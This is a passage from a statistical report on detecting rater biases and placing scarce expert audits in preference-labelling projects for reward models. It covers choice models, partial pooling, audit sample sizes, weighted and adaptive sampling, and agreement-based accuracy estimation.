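A low $b_c$ shows that raters do badly in a context but does not explain why. The questions may simply be hard, or some feature of the answers may be misleading people. A second model addresses this by predicting which answer the rater chooses. Call the answer on the left $A$ and the one on the right $B$. Let $q$ be 1 if $A$ is correct and −1 if $B$ is correct, and let $x$ be 1 if $A$ sounds more confident and −1 if $B$ does. Then

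$$\log\frac{P(\text{choose } A)}{P(\text{choose } B)} = s + \beta_c\,q + \gamma_c\,x$$

The term $s$ is any preference for the left-hand side, $\beta_c$ is how strongly raters favour the correct answer in context $c$, and $\gamma_c$ is how strongly they favour the confident one. Raters lean towards confident answers when $\gamma_c$ is positive and towards cautious ones when it is negative.

In the cooking and medical comparisons from the opening section, the log-odds of a correct choice are $\beta_c + \gamma_c$ when the correct answer also sounds surer and $\beta_c - \gamma_c$ when the wrong answer does, ignoring any preference for one side. In medicine, raters were right 95% of the time in the first case and 45% in the second, or 2.94 and −0.20 logits. $\beta_c$ is half the sum of these two logits, and $\gamma_c$ is half their difference.

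| Topic | Correct answer sounds surer | Wrong answer sounds surer | Average accuracy | $\beta_c$ | $\gamma_c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.85 | 0 |
| Medicine | 95% | 45% | 70% | 1.37 | 1.57 |

Average accuracy is the same for both topics, so the first model would show no difference. The second model estimates a strong bias towards confident answers in medicine and none in cooking. It also shows that raters are better at recognising the correct answer in medicine, but that a confident tone affects their choices there more than correctness does. These coefficients are on the same scale as Bradley–Terry scores, so a reward model that learned the medical labels perfectly would score a confident, wrong answer 0.20 above a cautious, correct one.

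For length, $x$ can be the logarithm of the ratio of the two word counts. If $\gamma_c$ is 0.5, an answer twice as long as the other gains 0.5 × log 2, or about 0.35 logits. Because length, tone and agreement with the user tend to vary together, analysts should include all three in the same model.

The gold items must include enough cases in which the feature favors the wrong answer. If the longer answer is correct in half the items, the two effects are easy to separate. If it is correct in 80%, the variance of $\gamma_c$ is about 1.6 times as large, and at 95% it is about five times as large. If the longer answer is always correct, the two effects are inseparable however many labels the project collects. Planted errors in two versions avoid this problem.

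Even a strong bias takes a fair number of answers to measure. With 450 independent medical answers, split evenly between the two cases in the table, the standard error of $\gamma_c$ is about 0.17, so an estimate of 1.57 is clearly different from zero. For one rater with 20 medical answers, the standard error is about 0.8, so the same estimate is only about two standard errors from zero. A project can usually estimate these effects for its workforce as a whole, but rarely for each rater.

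### Partial pooling

An analyst could estimate rater accuracy separately for each context, but the estimates for contexts with few audits would vary widely by chance. A single estimate for all contexts would avoid that variation but hide any real differences between them. Partial pooling is a compromise that moves each context's estimate towards the average, by a lot if the context has few audits and very little if it has many.

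If $y_c$ is a context's own log-odds, $s_c$ its standard error, $m$ the average of all contexts and $\tau$ the standard deviation of the true values around that average, the pooled estimate is

$$m + w_c(y_c - m), \qquad w_c = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s_c^2}$$

The same reasoning earlier raised the estimate for a rater who had scored 13 out of 20. Zupanc and Štrumbelj use pooling in their study of nearly 80,000 scores by 221 raters because some raters would look extreme purely by chance. They estimate that 10% of essays receive a score at least 5 points from their true quality on a 50-point scale, and attribute most of the impact to random rater error rather than bias.

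In the invented project, $m$ is 1.82 logits and $\tau$ is 0.37. If experts audit 20 labels in each category, there is about an even chance that at least one of the 19 good categories will have 14 or fewer correct labels. A good category with 14 correct labels has a raw accuracy of 70%, but pooling raises the estimate to 81%, which is closer to the true 87%.

Unfortunately, pooling also makes the bad category look better. The table assumes that its audits come out at exactly 55%.

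| Audits in the bad category | Raw accuracy | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 55% | 76% |
| 40 | 55% | 71% |
| 100 | 55% | 64% |
| 400 | 55% | 58% |

With 20 audits, a category whose labels are barely better than coin flips appears to be 76% accurate. The formula assumes that the true values follow a bell curve, and with this spread, a category 1.6 logits below the average would be extremely rare. The formula therefore treats most of the gap as sampling error.

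A different assumption leads to the opposite conclusion. Suppose each category is either good, with 87% accuracy, or bad, with 55%, and that one in twenty is bad. This category's 11 correct labels out of 20 are about 460 times as likely if it is bad as if it is good, which raises the probability that it is bad from 5% to 96%. Auditors on real projects do not know the two accuracy levels in advance, but they can choose a distribution that permits occasional extreme values. They should also report the raw figure and the number of audits beside every pooled estimate.

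The average that the model pools towards also matters. If the model includes a context effect, it pulls a rater's result in the bad category towards the other raters' average in that category. Fifty raters with nine gold items each provide enough data to place that average near 55%. If the analyst leaves out the context effect, the model instead pulls the result towards the rater's overall accuracy of about 85%, which understates the problem.

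Pooling information across raters requires enough raters to estimate how much they typically differ. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin, 2026) recommends estimating raters independently when the panel is small, such as five people.

### When few raters judge the same work

If one rater scores essays A to J and another scores essays K to T, lower scores from the second rater may mean a harsher rater or weaker essays, and collecting more scores this way will not show which. Exam boards therefore link raters by having several of them score some of the same work. *Item response theory model highlighting rating scale of a rubric* recommends at least two raters for every examinee, in combinations that change several times during the exam. In *Strengthening the Ties That Bind*, all raters in a session of the Test of Spoken English scored the same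 six benchmark tapes in addition to their normal work.

Studies disagree about how many links are enough. Wind and Jones (2018), in *The Stabilizing Influences of Linking Set Size and Model–Data Fit*, found that estimates held up well with smaller linking sets, although rater estimates suffered more than examinee or task estimates. Simulations reported in *Determining the influence of different linking patterns* gave almost identical results with three, six or eight linking performances per examiner, with correlations of 0.99 to 1.0. In another simulation that the paper cites, estimates became steadily less consistent as the number of links fell. The paper also mentions guidance that 7% linking data can be sufficient, but calls the evidence for this very sparse.

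When a preference project buys one label per comparison, raters share no items in their ordinary work, so the gold items must provide the links between them. In the scheme proposed earlier, each rater sees 40 items from a pool of 200 and ten raters see each item, so any two raters share about seven items. That overlap compares well with the exam simulations for estimating overall accuracy. But with 20 categories, two raters share only about one item for every three categories. Knowing the correct answers helps a great deal, but two raters who saw different medical items may still score differently because one set was harder.

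A rater's overall severity is easier to detect than an interaction between rater and context. In simulations reported in *Detecting Rater Effects under Rating Designs with Varying Levels of Missingness*, by Stafford, Wolfe and colleagues, missing ratings made almost no difference to the detection of severe raters. *Detecting Rater Biases in Sparse Rater-Mediated Assessment Networks* (2021) found that differential rater functioning could still be detected in designs with various kinds and amounts of overlap, but the sensitivity of the tests varied between designs. When a test finds no bias in a sparse design, the result is therefore hard to interpret until the analyst knows what that design could have detected. The analyst can estimate this by simulating labels with a bias of known size, using the project's own assignment of items to raters, and counting how often the test detects the bias.

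*Does Sparseness Matter?* (Wind, Jones and Grajeda, 2023) compared the many-facet model with generalizability theory, which, like Palermo's analysis, divides the variance in scores among its sources. The many-facet model revealed bias more readily in sparse simulated data.

Sparse data can also make raters look biased when they are not. Suppose a rater works in four contexts and has a real weakness of 2 logits in one of them. This lowers the rater's overall estimate by a quarter of that, or 0.5 logits. The rater then seems to do 0.5 logits too well in each of the other three contexts, which is above the 0.43 limit for a negligible difference. Wind (2023), in *A sequential approach to detecting differential rater functioning*, adapted a method from research on biased test questions to separate real biases from artificial ones like these three. Sequential methods typically deal with the largest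 bias first and then re-estimate the rest. In this example, giving the rater a separate estimate for the weak context would restore the overall estimate and remove the three artificial biases. Wind's method changed which raters were judged biased in a real writing exam, and it was more accurate in simulations across a variety of designs.

### How strong a bias must be

Aubin, St-Onge and Renaud (2018), in *Detecting rater bias using a person-fit statistic*, used simulation to measure how often a statistical test detects a biased rater. The simulated clinical exam had 48 students and 12 stations. One rater at each station marked every student pass or fail on ten checklist items, so each rater gave 480 marks. To create a biased rater, the researchers set a random 10% to 60% of the rater's marks to fail for a severe rater, or to pass for a lenient one. They varied the number of biased raters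 from one to six and ran each of the 72 combinations 1,000 times.

The test, known as $l_z$, measures how probable a rater's whole pattern of marks is, given the difficulty of the checklist items and the students' overall ability. It detected about 90% of severe raters when the researchers had altered more than half the checklist, and about 15% of lenient raters when they had altered a tenth of the marks. Averaged over all conditions, it detected 84% of severe raters and 31% of lenient ones.

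Most of the difference arises because the exam was easy. If 80% of marks are already passes, setting 48 marks to fail changes about 38 of them, while setting them to pass changes only about ten. Preference labels have a similar asymmetry, since a bias towards long answers causes no mistakes where the longer answer is correct.

About 5% of unbiased raters also failed the test, as intended. Aubin and colleagues infer that a rater who fails is most likely biased, but this depends on how many biased raters there are. If one of the 12 raters is slightly lenient, the test produces on average 0.15 true flags and 0.55 false flags from the other 11, so only about one flag in five is correct. If that one rater is instead very severe, about three flags in five are correct.

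These rates are probably optimistic. Aubin and colleagues assumed that the difficulty of every checklist item was known, and they simulated only one type of bias at a time. They also scattered the altered marks at random over the rater's work, so the simulation tested general severity and leniency. A bias confined to one context would affect fewer marks, but a test aimed at that context could find it more easily than a test of the whole record.

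### Assumptions that newer models relax

Mignemi and colleagues' model is a useful guide to what the standard one leaves out. It drops four common assumptions.

| Common assumption | What the newer model allows |
|---|---|
| All raters are equally consistent | Raters differ in how sharply they distinguish good work from bad |
| A rater is equally severe with everyone | A rater can have a separate bias for each person |
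| The order of the work makes no difference | The previous performance can affect the next score, and raters' sharpness can change along the way |
| The quality of the work follows a bell curve | Quality can have any distribution, including several clusters |

The model represents consistency with a factor $\phi$, called discrimination, which multiplies the gap between a person's quality and the difficulty of reaching a score. $\phi$ has one component for the rater and one for the task. If the gap is 1 logit, the higher score has a 73% chance when $\phi$ is 1 but only a 62% chance when $\phi$ is 0.5. A careless preference rater would similarly have a low $\phi$, and their choices would be closer to 50–50 without favouring either answer.

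For the order of the work, the model lets a rater's severity towards the current person depend on the quality of the previous one:

$$\eta_{r}^{t} \sim N(\rho_r\,\theta^{t-1},\ \omega_r^2)$$

Here $\eta_r^t$ is rater $r$'s extra severity towards the person in position $t$, and $\theta^{t-1}$ is the previous person's quality. The variance $\omega_r^2$ measures how much the rater's severity varies from person to person. If $\rho_r$ is 0.3 and the previous person was 1.5 logits above average, the rater is on average 0.45 logits harsher towards the next person. A preference project that records the order of its comparisons could test for a similar effect by adding a feature of the previous comparison to the choice model, such as whether the confident answer in that comparison was plainly wrong.

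The separate bias for each person is harder to transfer to preference raters. Exam raters usually give the same person several scores, so unusual harshness toward that person shows up as a pattern across those scores. A preference rater makes only one choice per comparison, which isn't enough to distinguish a bias specific to that comparison from an ordinary mistake. An auditor can measure effects that many comparisons share, such as those of topic, tone or length, with a few hundred gold answers or audits, provided enough of them fall in the relevant contexts.

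## Placing a small number of audits where they can find a bad context

Unlike gold items, audits can expose a problem that nobody suspected. But when experts audit only 1% of the labels, what they can find depends largely on which 1% they choose.

### Uniform random audits

The simplest design gives every label the same chance of an audit. Suppose the experts in the invented project audit 1,000 of the 100,000 labels this way. They can estimate overall accuracy, which is really 85.4%, to within about 2.2 percentage points.

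About 50 of the audits fall in each of the 20 categories. In the bad category, 50 audits give a margin of error of about 14 points, so the interval runs from 41% to 69%, well below the 87% in the other categories. A rule that flags any category with 35 or fewer correct labels out of 50 would catch the bad one about 99% of the time. It would have about a one in forty chance of flagging any of the 19 good categories.

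With 200 audits, only about ten fall in the bad category, and the margin of error grows to 31 points, giving an interval from 24% to 86%. No rule for flagging categories works well with so few audits. Flagging those with five or fewer correct labels out of ten catches the bad one only half the time, while raising the cutoff to seven catches it 90% of the time but also flags two or three good ones.

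Even 1,000 audits cannot show which raters are responsible for low accuracy in a bad category. Fifty raters and 20 categories make 1,000 combinations, so each gets one audit on average. If accuracy in the bad category averages 55%, all 50 raters may be right 55% of the time, or 25 may be right 87% of the time and the other 25 only 23% of the time. One audit per rater cannot distinguish these cases. A second round of 250 audits would give each rater five in that category. If the raters do form these two groups, flagging anyone with two or fewer correct labels would pass 98% of the good raters and catch 92% of the bad ones.

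### How many audits a category needs

A project can work out the number of audits before it starts. Let $p_0$ be the accuracy it expects in a category and $p_1$ the lower accuracy that it wants to detect. The number of random audits required in that category is about

$$n = \left(\frac{z_\alpha\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + z_\beta\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_0 - p_1}\right)^2$$

Here $z_\alpha$ sets the risk of a false alarm and $z_\beta$ sets the power, which is the chance of detecting a fall that has really happened. A one-sided 5% risk gives $z_\alpha = 1.645$, and 80% power gives $z_\beta = 0.842$. For a fall from 87% to 77%,

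$$n = \left(\frac{1.645 \times 0.336 + 0.842 \times 0.421}{0.10}\right)^2 \approx 83$$

Testing 20 categories at a 5% risk each would produce about one false alarm even if nothing were wrong. The simplest correction divides the 5% among the categories, so each test has a risk of 0.25%. This raises $z_\alpha$ to 2.807 and the number of audits to 169.

| Accuracy falls from 87% to | Audits to test one category | Audits per category to test 20 | Total for 20 categories |
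|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 308 | 643 | 12,860 |
| 77% | 83 | 169 | 3,380 |
| 67% | 23 | 45 | 900 |
| 55% | 10 | 19 | 380 |

Detecting a fall half as large takes roughly four times as many audits. A thousand audits are therefore plenty to find a category where labels are little better than coin flips, but too few to reliably find a ten-point fall in one of 20 categories. The formula relies on a normal approximation, so the smallest audit counts it gives are rough. It also assumes that the 87% baseline is known exactly and that the expert's answer is correct.

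### Small categories and equal numbers

Uniform audits work poorly when the bad category is small. If it holds 1% of the labels instead of 5%, only about ten of 1,000 uniform audits will fall in it. Getting 83 audits into it would take about 8,300 in total, and 169 would take 16,900. Such a failure would lower overall accuracy by only 0.3 points.

The remedy is to sample each category separately. If the project audits 50 labels in every category, the margin of error in the small category shrinks from 31 points to 14. *SciIntBench* (2026), a test of whether language models respect research integrity, used this kind of design to check its automated judges. People labelled 200 answers from each of five styles of prompt, enough to measure 90% agreement to within about four points in each style. Agreement was lowest for covert prompts.

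Equal numbers overrepresent small categories, so a simple average of the audits would be wrong. The project should instead calculate the accuracy in each category and weight it by that category's share of the work. If category $h$ holds a share $W_h$ of the labels and its audited accuracy is $\hat\theta_h$, the overall estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \sum_h W_h\,\hat\theta_h$$

Suppose the project suspects the bad category, which again holds 5% of the labels, and puts 500 of its 1,000 audits there, spreading the rest over the other 19. The audited labels are right only 71% of the time, but weighting each category by its share of all labels gives the correct overall accuracy, 0.05 × 55% + 0.95 × 87% = 85.4%. The margin for the bad category falls from 14 points to about 4, while the margin for overall accuracy rises from 2.2 points to 2.8. This is worthwhile if the suspicion is right, but if the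 bad category is one of the other 19, it gets about 26 audits instead of the 50 it would get from an even spread.

Splitting audits equally among categories can reduce the precision of the overall estimate much more when the categories differ widely in size. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, sorted a language model's answers to 8,000 exam questions into groups of very different sizes, based on the model's stated confidence. With 200 simulated audits, the typical error in overall accuracy was 4.56 percentage points when every group got the same number of audits, but 2.46 when each group got a number in proportion to its size. The equal split was about as precise as 58 audits allocated in proportion to group size.

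Neyman allocation, a classical rule, gives the most precise overall estimate by making the number of audits in each category proportional to $W_h S_h$, where $S_h$ is the standard deviation of the results there. In the invented project, the bad category would get 72 of 1,000 audits, compared with 50 under uniform sampling, and the overall estimate would barely improve. The rule is also a poor guide for finding bad contexts, because $S_h$ is zero both where raters are always right and where they are always wrong. To find failures, a project should first give every important category enough audits, then place the remainder to improve the overall estimate.

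### Auditing where raters disagree or a model has doubts

Audits, like survey back-checks, find more errors when they target suspicious cases, such as comparisons on which two raters disagree. The invented project buys only one label per comparison, so to detect disagreement it would have to pay for a second label on a sample of comparisons.

How useful those second labels are depends on why the raters fail. If raters split 55 to 45 on every comparison in the bad category, two independent raters disagree about half the time, compared with 23% of the time where they split 87 to 13. The experts could then find the bad category by its high disagreement rate. If instead a misleading cue leads every rater to the same wrong answer on 45% of the comparisons, and they all answer the rest correctly, the raters never disagree, so the category with the most errors has the lowest disagreement rate.

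A model trained on the same labels has the same weakness, since it would be confident about those wrong answers too.

A more elaborate method compares each label with the labels on similar prompts. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (Song, Watson and colleagues, 2026) tests this on the 160,800 Anthropic comparisons that Wu used. For each comparison, a program finds 15 similar prompts and shows them to a language model one at a time, with their labels. It records how much each example changes the probability that the model gives to the label being checked. It then flags labels whose average change is unusually large or small compared with the averages for similar prompts.

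The researchers flagged 8,500 comparisons and had a second language model judge them. It found fault with 32.4% of the flagged labels and 14.9% of a random sample, so an auditor would find about twice as many errors per hour among the flagged ones. One group of errors looked normal until the model saw similar comparisons, and filters that score comparisons individually missed more than 99% of them. But no human experts took part in this check, and when Song and colleagues had three companies' models judge flagged and random pairs from the test data, all three agreed on only 48%. The method may also miss a bias that affects a whole neighbourhood in the same way, because it looks for labels that conflict with their neighbours.

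Targeted audits are a sensible way to collect examples of mistakes. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) improved a set of labelling instructions by using cases on which language models gave different labels. The experts did not see the models' predictions. Any audit should take the same precaution, because an expert who knows that a label is suspect may be quicker to call it wrong. But an estimate of accuracy from these audits must correct for how the project chose the sample.

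### Why some audits must stay random

The correction gives each audited label a weight equal to one divided by its chance of selection. Let $\pi_i$ be the chance of auditing label $i$, and let $z_i$ be 1 if the label is right and 0 if it is wrong. With $N$ labels in total, the estimate of overall accuracy is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\ \text{audited}} \frac{z_i}{\pi_i}$$

A label with a 10% chance of an audit counts ten times if the experts audit it and not at all otherwise. On average it contributes 0.1 × 10 = 1 times its true value, so the estimate has no bias. In the earlier example, each audit had a weight of 10 in the suspect category and 190 elsewhere. The experts found 275 correct labels in the suspect category and 435 elsewhere. This gives (275 × 10 + 435 × 190) / 100,000 = 85.4%, the same answer as before.

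The correction fails if some labels have no chance of an audit, because one divided by zero is undefined. A project that audits only doubtful labels learns nothing about the confident ones, however many audits it does. The usual solution is to mix targeted and random selection:

$$\pi_i = \varepsilon u + (1-\varepsilon)\,t_i$$

Here $u$ is the chance under uniform sampling, $t_i$ is the chance under the targeted rule and $\varepsilon$ is the random share.

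Placing only a tiny share of the audits at random removes the bias but leaves the estimate very unstable. Suppose a model doubts 5,000 of the 100,000 labels. If the project spends 950 of its 1,000 audits on those and places 50 at random, each audited ordinary label has a weight of 2,000. One extra mistake among the audited ordinary labels then moves the estimate of overall accuracy by two points, and the margin of error is about nine points. If the project splits the audits evenly, each audited ordinary label has a weight of 200 and the margin is about three points.

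Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) show in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* how much error can increase when human checks are placed according to a program's misplaced confidence. For each of 19 question-answering systems, they estimated how often people would say that an answer's cited source supported it. A program had already scored every answer, and the researchers sorted the answers into ten bands by score. They compared allocating human checks in proportion to each band's size with shifting checks toward bands where the scores implied more uncertainty. The effect of shifting checks ranged from a 49.5% fall in mean squared error for one system to a 71.7% rise for another. For the system with the 71.7% rise, the program's scores implied near certainty about the answers in the top band, so the rule cut the checks there from 25 to five, even though people had approved only 77% of those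 answers.

Sorting items into bands by an automatic judge's score before sampling was much safer. On three sets of preference data, the error was 7–62% higher without this step. Liu, Zou and colleagues therefore recommend starting with proportional sampling within bands and adding complications only if evidence shows they help. They checked a quarter of the items, far more than most audits do, and they warn that ten bands can be too many when few items can be audited. The benefit of unequal sampling may also be modest. In a calculation in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026), it reduced the number of human reviews by at most 12.9%, even when an automatic judge was much better in one group than in another.

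Model predictions can also make the estimate itself more precise. *Active Statistical Inference* (2024) starts with the model's prediction for every item and uses the checked items to correct it. For an audit, let $f_i$ be the predicted chance that label $i$ is right and let $a_i$ be 1 if the experts audited it and 0 if they did not:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \left[f_i + \frac{a_i}{\pi_i}\,(z_i - f_i)\right]$$

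The better the predictions, the smaller the corrections and the more precise the estimate. Bad predictions widen the interval, but the estimate remains unbiased because the experts checked a random selection of labels. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tested a related method with automatic judges that all failed together on about 8% of the items, and the intervals remained valid.

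Using a model's uncertainty estimates to choose the audits is riskier. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, estimated a presidential candidate's approval rate from survey data, using a model whose uncertainty estimates were unreliable. Choosing people for whom the estimated uncertainty was high gave a less precise answer than choosing people at random. To fix this, they estimate how well the uncertainty estimates predict actual errors and use the result to decide how much of the sampling should be random. With enough data, this does at least as well as either method alone.

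### Letting early audits guide later ones

A project can also audit in rounds. In the first round, the experts audit ten labels in each of the invented project's 20 categories. They then audit 40 more in each of the four categories with the lowest scores, and report a problem if 28 or fewer of the 40 are correct. The bad category is among those four about 91% of the time, and when it is, the second round confirms the problem 98% of the time. Overall, the experts find the bad category about 89% of the time. If they instead spread the same 360 audits evenly, with 18 in each category, and flag categories with ten or fewer correct labels, they find it only 61% of the time. Both plans have about a 1–2% risk of a false alarm.

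Shortlisted categories must be judged on the second round alone. Some good categories reach the shortlist through bad luck, and combining the two rounds would make them look worse than they are. *CleanScore* (2026) similarly requires a project to base its allocation on pilot data and not on the results of the final audit. When Liu, Zou and colleagues pooled pilot labels with later ones in the ordinary way, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only 88–94% of the time.

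Thompson sampling updates the plan after every audit. It keeps a range of plausible accuracies for each category, draws one value at random from each range, and audits a label from the category with the lowest draw. The result narrows or shifts that category's range. Categories with poor results get more audits, but categories with few audits still get some because their wide ranges sometimes produce the lowest draw.

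Ji, Logan and colleagues (2020), in *Active Bayesian Assessment of Black-Box Classifiers*, used Thompson sampling to find the category in which a model made the most mistakes. On a set of about 7,500 messages in 20 categories, it had to check 16.9% of them, compared with 53.9% for random sampling. On an encyclopedia dataset where the model was 99% accurate, it had to check 11.6%, compared with 8.0% for random sampling. The method finds a worst category even when nothing is wrong, so the project still has to decide whether that category's accuracy is acceptable. *TS-Neyman* (2026) instead uses Thompson sampling to learn the allocation that gives the most precise overall average.

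An ordinary 95% interval does not allow for auditors who watch the results as they arrive and stop when the interval looks good. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (Lin, Krever and colleagues, 2026) uses a confidence sequence, a series of intervals designed to be valid whenever the auditor stops. Its method, ATLAS, predicts the errors in each group of labels and directs more audits to large, uncertain groups. It also selects a share of the audits at random and weights the results by the chance of selection.

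The researchers tested ATLAS on 33,403 labels of wildlife recordings from Kenya that already had expert answers. ATLAS needed a median of 603 audits to estimate the overall error rate to within two points. The same intervals with uniform sampling needed 814, and an older method needed 4,021. On three other datasets, targeting saved only 4–19% of the audits compared with uniform sampling. The savings were larger, at 36–71%, for more complicated measures such as the average accuracy of the three worst categories, which is closer to what someone looking for a bad context wants to know. Checking the same workforce every month raises further problems of repeated testing.

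### Contexts that nobody listed

Separate sampling helps only with contexts that the project has already recorded. If a bad context is not on the list, the experts depend on random audits to reach it. Suppose it holds 0.5% of the work. Each random audit misses it with probability 0.995, so 200 audits all miss it with probability

$$0.995^{200} \approx 0.37$$

The rule of three turns this around. If $n$ random audits contain no example of something, the highest share that remains plausible at 95% confidence solves $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, which gives

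$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If 200 audits contain no legal questions, legal questions could still make up to 1.5% of the work. Lowering that limit to 0.5% would take about 600 audits with no legal questions. Likewise, if an expert audits 50 medical labels and finds no mistakes, the error rate could still be up to about 6%.

Random audits can sample a bad context without revealing it. A thousand random audits would include about five labels from a context that makes up 0.5% of the work. If raters are right 55% of the time there, two or three of those labels would be wrong, among about 145 errors from other contexts. An expert reading through the errors would have little reason to connect those two or three.

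Slice discovery methods search for such connections automatically. A slice is a group of similar items, and *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines an error slice as one whose average error exceeds the overall average by a set amount. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) describes the usual steps. A program converts each item into a list of numbers that represents its content, sometimes shortens the list, groups items with similar numbers and ranks the groups by accuracy. In a preference audit, the items would be the audited comparisons. Nobody has to guess the groups beforehand, as *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) points out.

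A search through many groups will probably find one that looks bad by chance. Suppose every label has the same 14.6% chance of being wrong, so no bad context exists. If the program sorts 1,000 audits into 50 groups of 20, there is still a 62% chance that at least one group contains seven or more errors (an accuracy of 65% or less). Someone reviewing that group will probably think of a reason for errors that arose by chance.

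A discovered group may also be misleading because the program has picked out only the failures. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) cites earlier work in which models did badly on the discovered slice but often not on the full set of items of that type. For example, a program might find a group of badly labelled questions about drug doses when raters do well on most dosage questions. The project should therefore write down what the group seems to have in common, find every comparison in the full dataset that fits the description and audit a fresh random sample of those comparisons. By the earlier formula, 10 to 20 audits are usually enough to detect a fall from 87% to 55%, because there is only one group to test.

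### What 210 expert-labelled pairs can support

*Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025), a study of whether language models give unfairly high scores to their own answers, used a sparse check on its human annotators. The researchers collected 5,364 answers from nine models to 596 prompts. Three trained annotators scored each answer on six qualities, such as helpfulness and conciseness, and the researchers used the average as the standard for judging the models' scores. A separate, more expert team checked the annotators by scoring a random 210 of the prompt–answer pairs, or 3.9%. The annotators' accuracy averaged 91% across the six qualities, ranging from 84% for helpfulness to 95% for conciseness and logical robustness.

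The 210 pairs were a random sample, so their results generalize to the whole set. If we count one judgement per pair, the interval around the 91% figure is 86% to 94%. The real interval may be a little narrower because each pair had several annotations. The same calculation for helpfulness gives 78% to 88%.

The check is much less informative about any one part of the data. The table shows roughly how many of the 210 randomly sampled pairs would come from each of several subgroups, and the interval for each if its accuracy were also 91%.

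| Part of the data | Expected pairs | Interval around 91% |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 210 | 86–94% |
| Prompts from HELM-Instruct, the largest source | 56 | 81–96% |
| Answers from one of the nine models | 23 | 73–97% |
| Prompts from Stanford Human Preferences, the smallest source | 16 | 68–98% |
| One model's answers to prompts from one source | 4 | Too few to be useful |

The row for a single model matters most because self-bias concerns how a judge treats one model's answers. If annotators also favoured that model's style, their scores would make the judge look fairer than it was. The biases in question are only about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the gap between the annotators' and experts' scores has a standard deviation of 0.1, detecting an average gap of 0.02 with 80% power would take about 196 expert-labelled pairs from that model, but the sample contains about 23. Spiliopoulou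 and colleagues got similar results when they replaced the human scores with those of other language models, which makes a purely human bias a less likely explanation but does not rule out a preference that people and models share.

The definition of accuracy was also generous. Three experts scored each pair, and an annotator's score counted as accurate if it fell within the range from the experts' lowest score to their highest. Most answers were good, so an annotator who gave high scores to everything could have done well. The results for conciseness suggest that this matters. Accuracy was 95%, but the correlation between the annotators' and the experts' average scores was only 0.12. For helpfulness, accuracy was lower, at 84%, but the correlation was higher, at 0.56.

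The 210 pairs are good evidence that the annotators generally scored within the experts' range. An audit meant to rule out a bad subgroup could instead have taken, for example, 70 pairs from each of three suspect subgroups. If accuracy in each were 91%, this would measure it to within about seven points, but it would leave the rest of the data unchecked.

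## What sparse audits can and cannot identify

Collecting more data narrows a margin of error, but it can't settle every question. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if enough data of the kind available would determine its value. Random audits make overall accuracy identifiable, although 50 audits give only a rough estimate. Labels cost far less than audits, so identifying accuracy from labels alone would save money.

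### Inferring accuracy from agreement

In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed a way to estimate how often people are right without knowing the right answers. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls the method a workhorse of crowdsourcing. It needs several raters to label the same comparisons, but the invented project buys only one label for each, so it would have to buy more.

The method works because accurate raters agree with one another more than inaccurate raters do. Suppose three raters are right with probabilities $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$, and their errors are independent. Raters 1 and 2 agree when both are right or both are wrong. If $a_{12}$ is the share of comparisons on which they agree, a little algebra gives

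$$(2p_1 - 1)(2p_2 - 1) = 2a_{12} - 1$$

Each of the three pairs provides one such equation, and together they determine each rater's accuracy:

$$(2p_1 - 1)^2 = \frac{(2a_{12} - 1)(2a_{13} - 1)}{2a_{23} - 1}$$

If raters 1 and 2 agree on 74% of comparisons, raters 1 and 3 on 58%, and raters 2 and 3 on 56%, the right-hand side is 0.48 × 0.16 / 0.12, or 0.64. Taking the positive square root, $2p_1 - 1$ is 0.8, so rater 1 is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for rater 2 and 60% for rater 3. The negative root, −0.8, would make the three raters right 10%, 20% and 40% of the time. The data fit both solutions equally well, and the analyst chooses the higher one by assuming that raters are mostly right.

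The full method allows a rater's error rate to depend on which answer is correct. It alternates between two steps, which *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) writes out. Let $z_{im}$ be rater $m$'s label for comparison $i$, $\theta_m(j \mid k)$ the chance that the rater chooses $j$ when $k$ is correct, and $\pi_k$ the share of comparisons in which $k$ is correct. The first step estimates the correct answer $y_i$ from the current error rates:

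$$P(y_i = k) \propto \pi_k \prod_m \theta_m(z_{im} \mid k)$$

The second step uses those probabilities to re-estimate the error rates, and updates $\pi_k$ in the same way:

$$\theta_m(j \mid k) = \frac{\sum_{i:\, z_{im} = j} P(y_i = k)}{\sum_i P(y_i = k)}$$

The program usually starts from the majority vote and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. If $A$ and $B are equally common as correct answers, and rater 1 chooses $A$ while the other two choose $B$, the odds in favour of $A$ are 9 × 1/4 × 2/3 = 1.5. This gives $A$ a 60% chance of being correct, even though the two less accurate raters chose $B$.

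Liu, Steyvers and Ihler note that reliability estimates from such methods can be almost as good as those based on known answers, but that the methods assume most workers are correct.

### Why a shared bias defeats the method

*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) states that the Dawid–Skene model assumes that each annotator behaves the same way throughout and that annotators' errors are independent given the correct answer. A rater whose judgement changes with the context violates the first assumption, and raters who are all misled by the same cue violate the second.

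Suppose several raters each label the same 1,000 medical comparisons. The table shows how often any two of them choose the left or right answer.

| | Second rater chooses left | Second rater chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| First rater chooses left | 410 | 90 |
| First rater chooses right | 90 | 410 |

Accurate raters could produce this table. If the correct answer is on the left half the time and each rater independently picks the correct answer 90% of the time, both raters choose left in 41% of the comparisons (0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.01).

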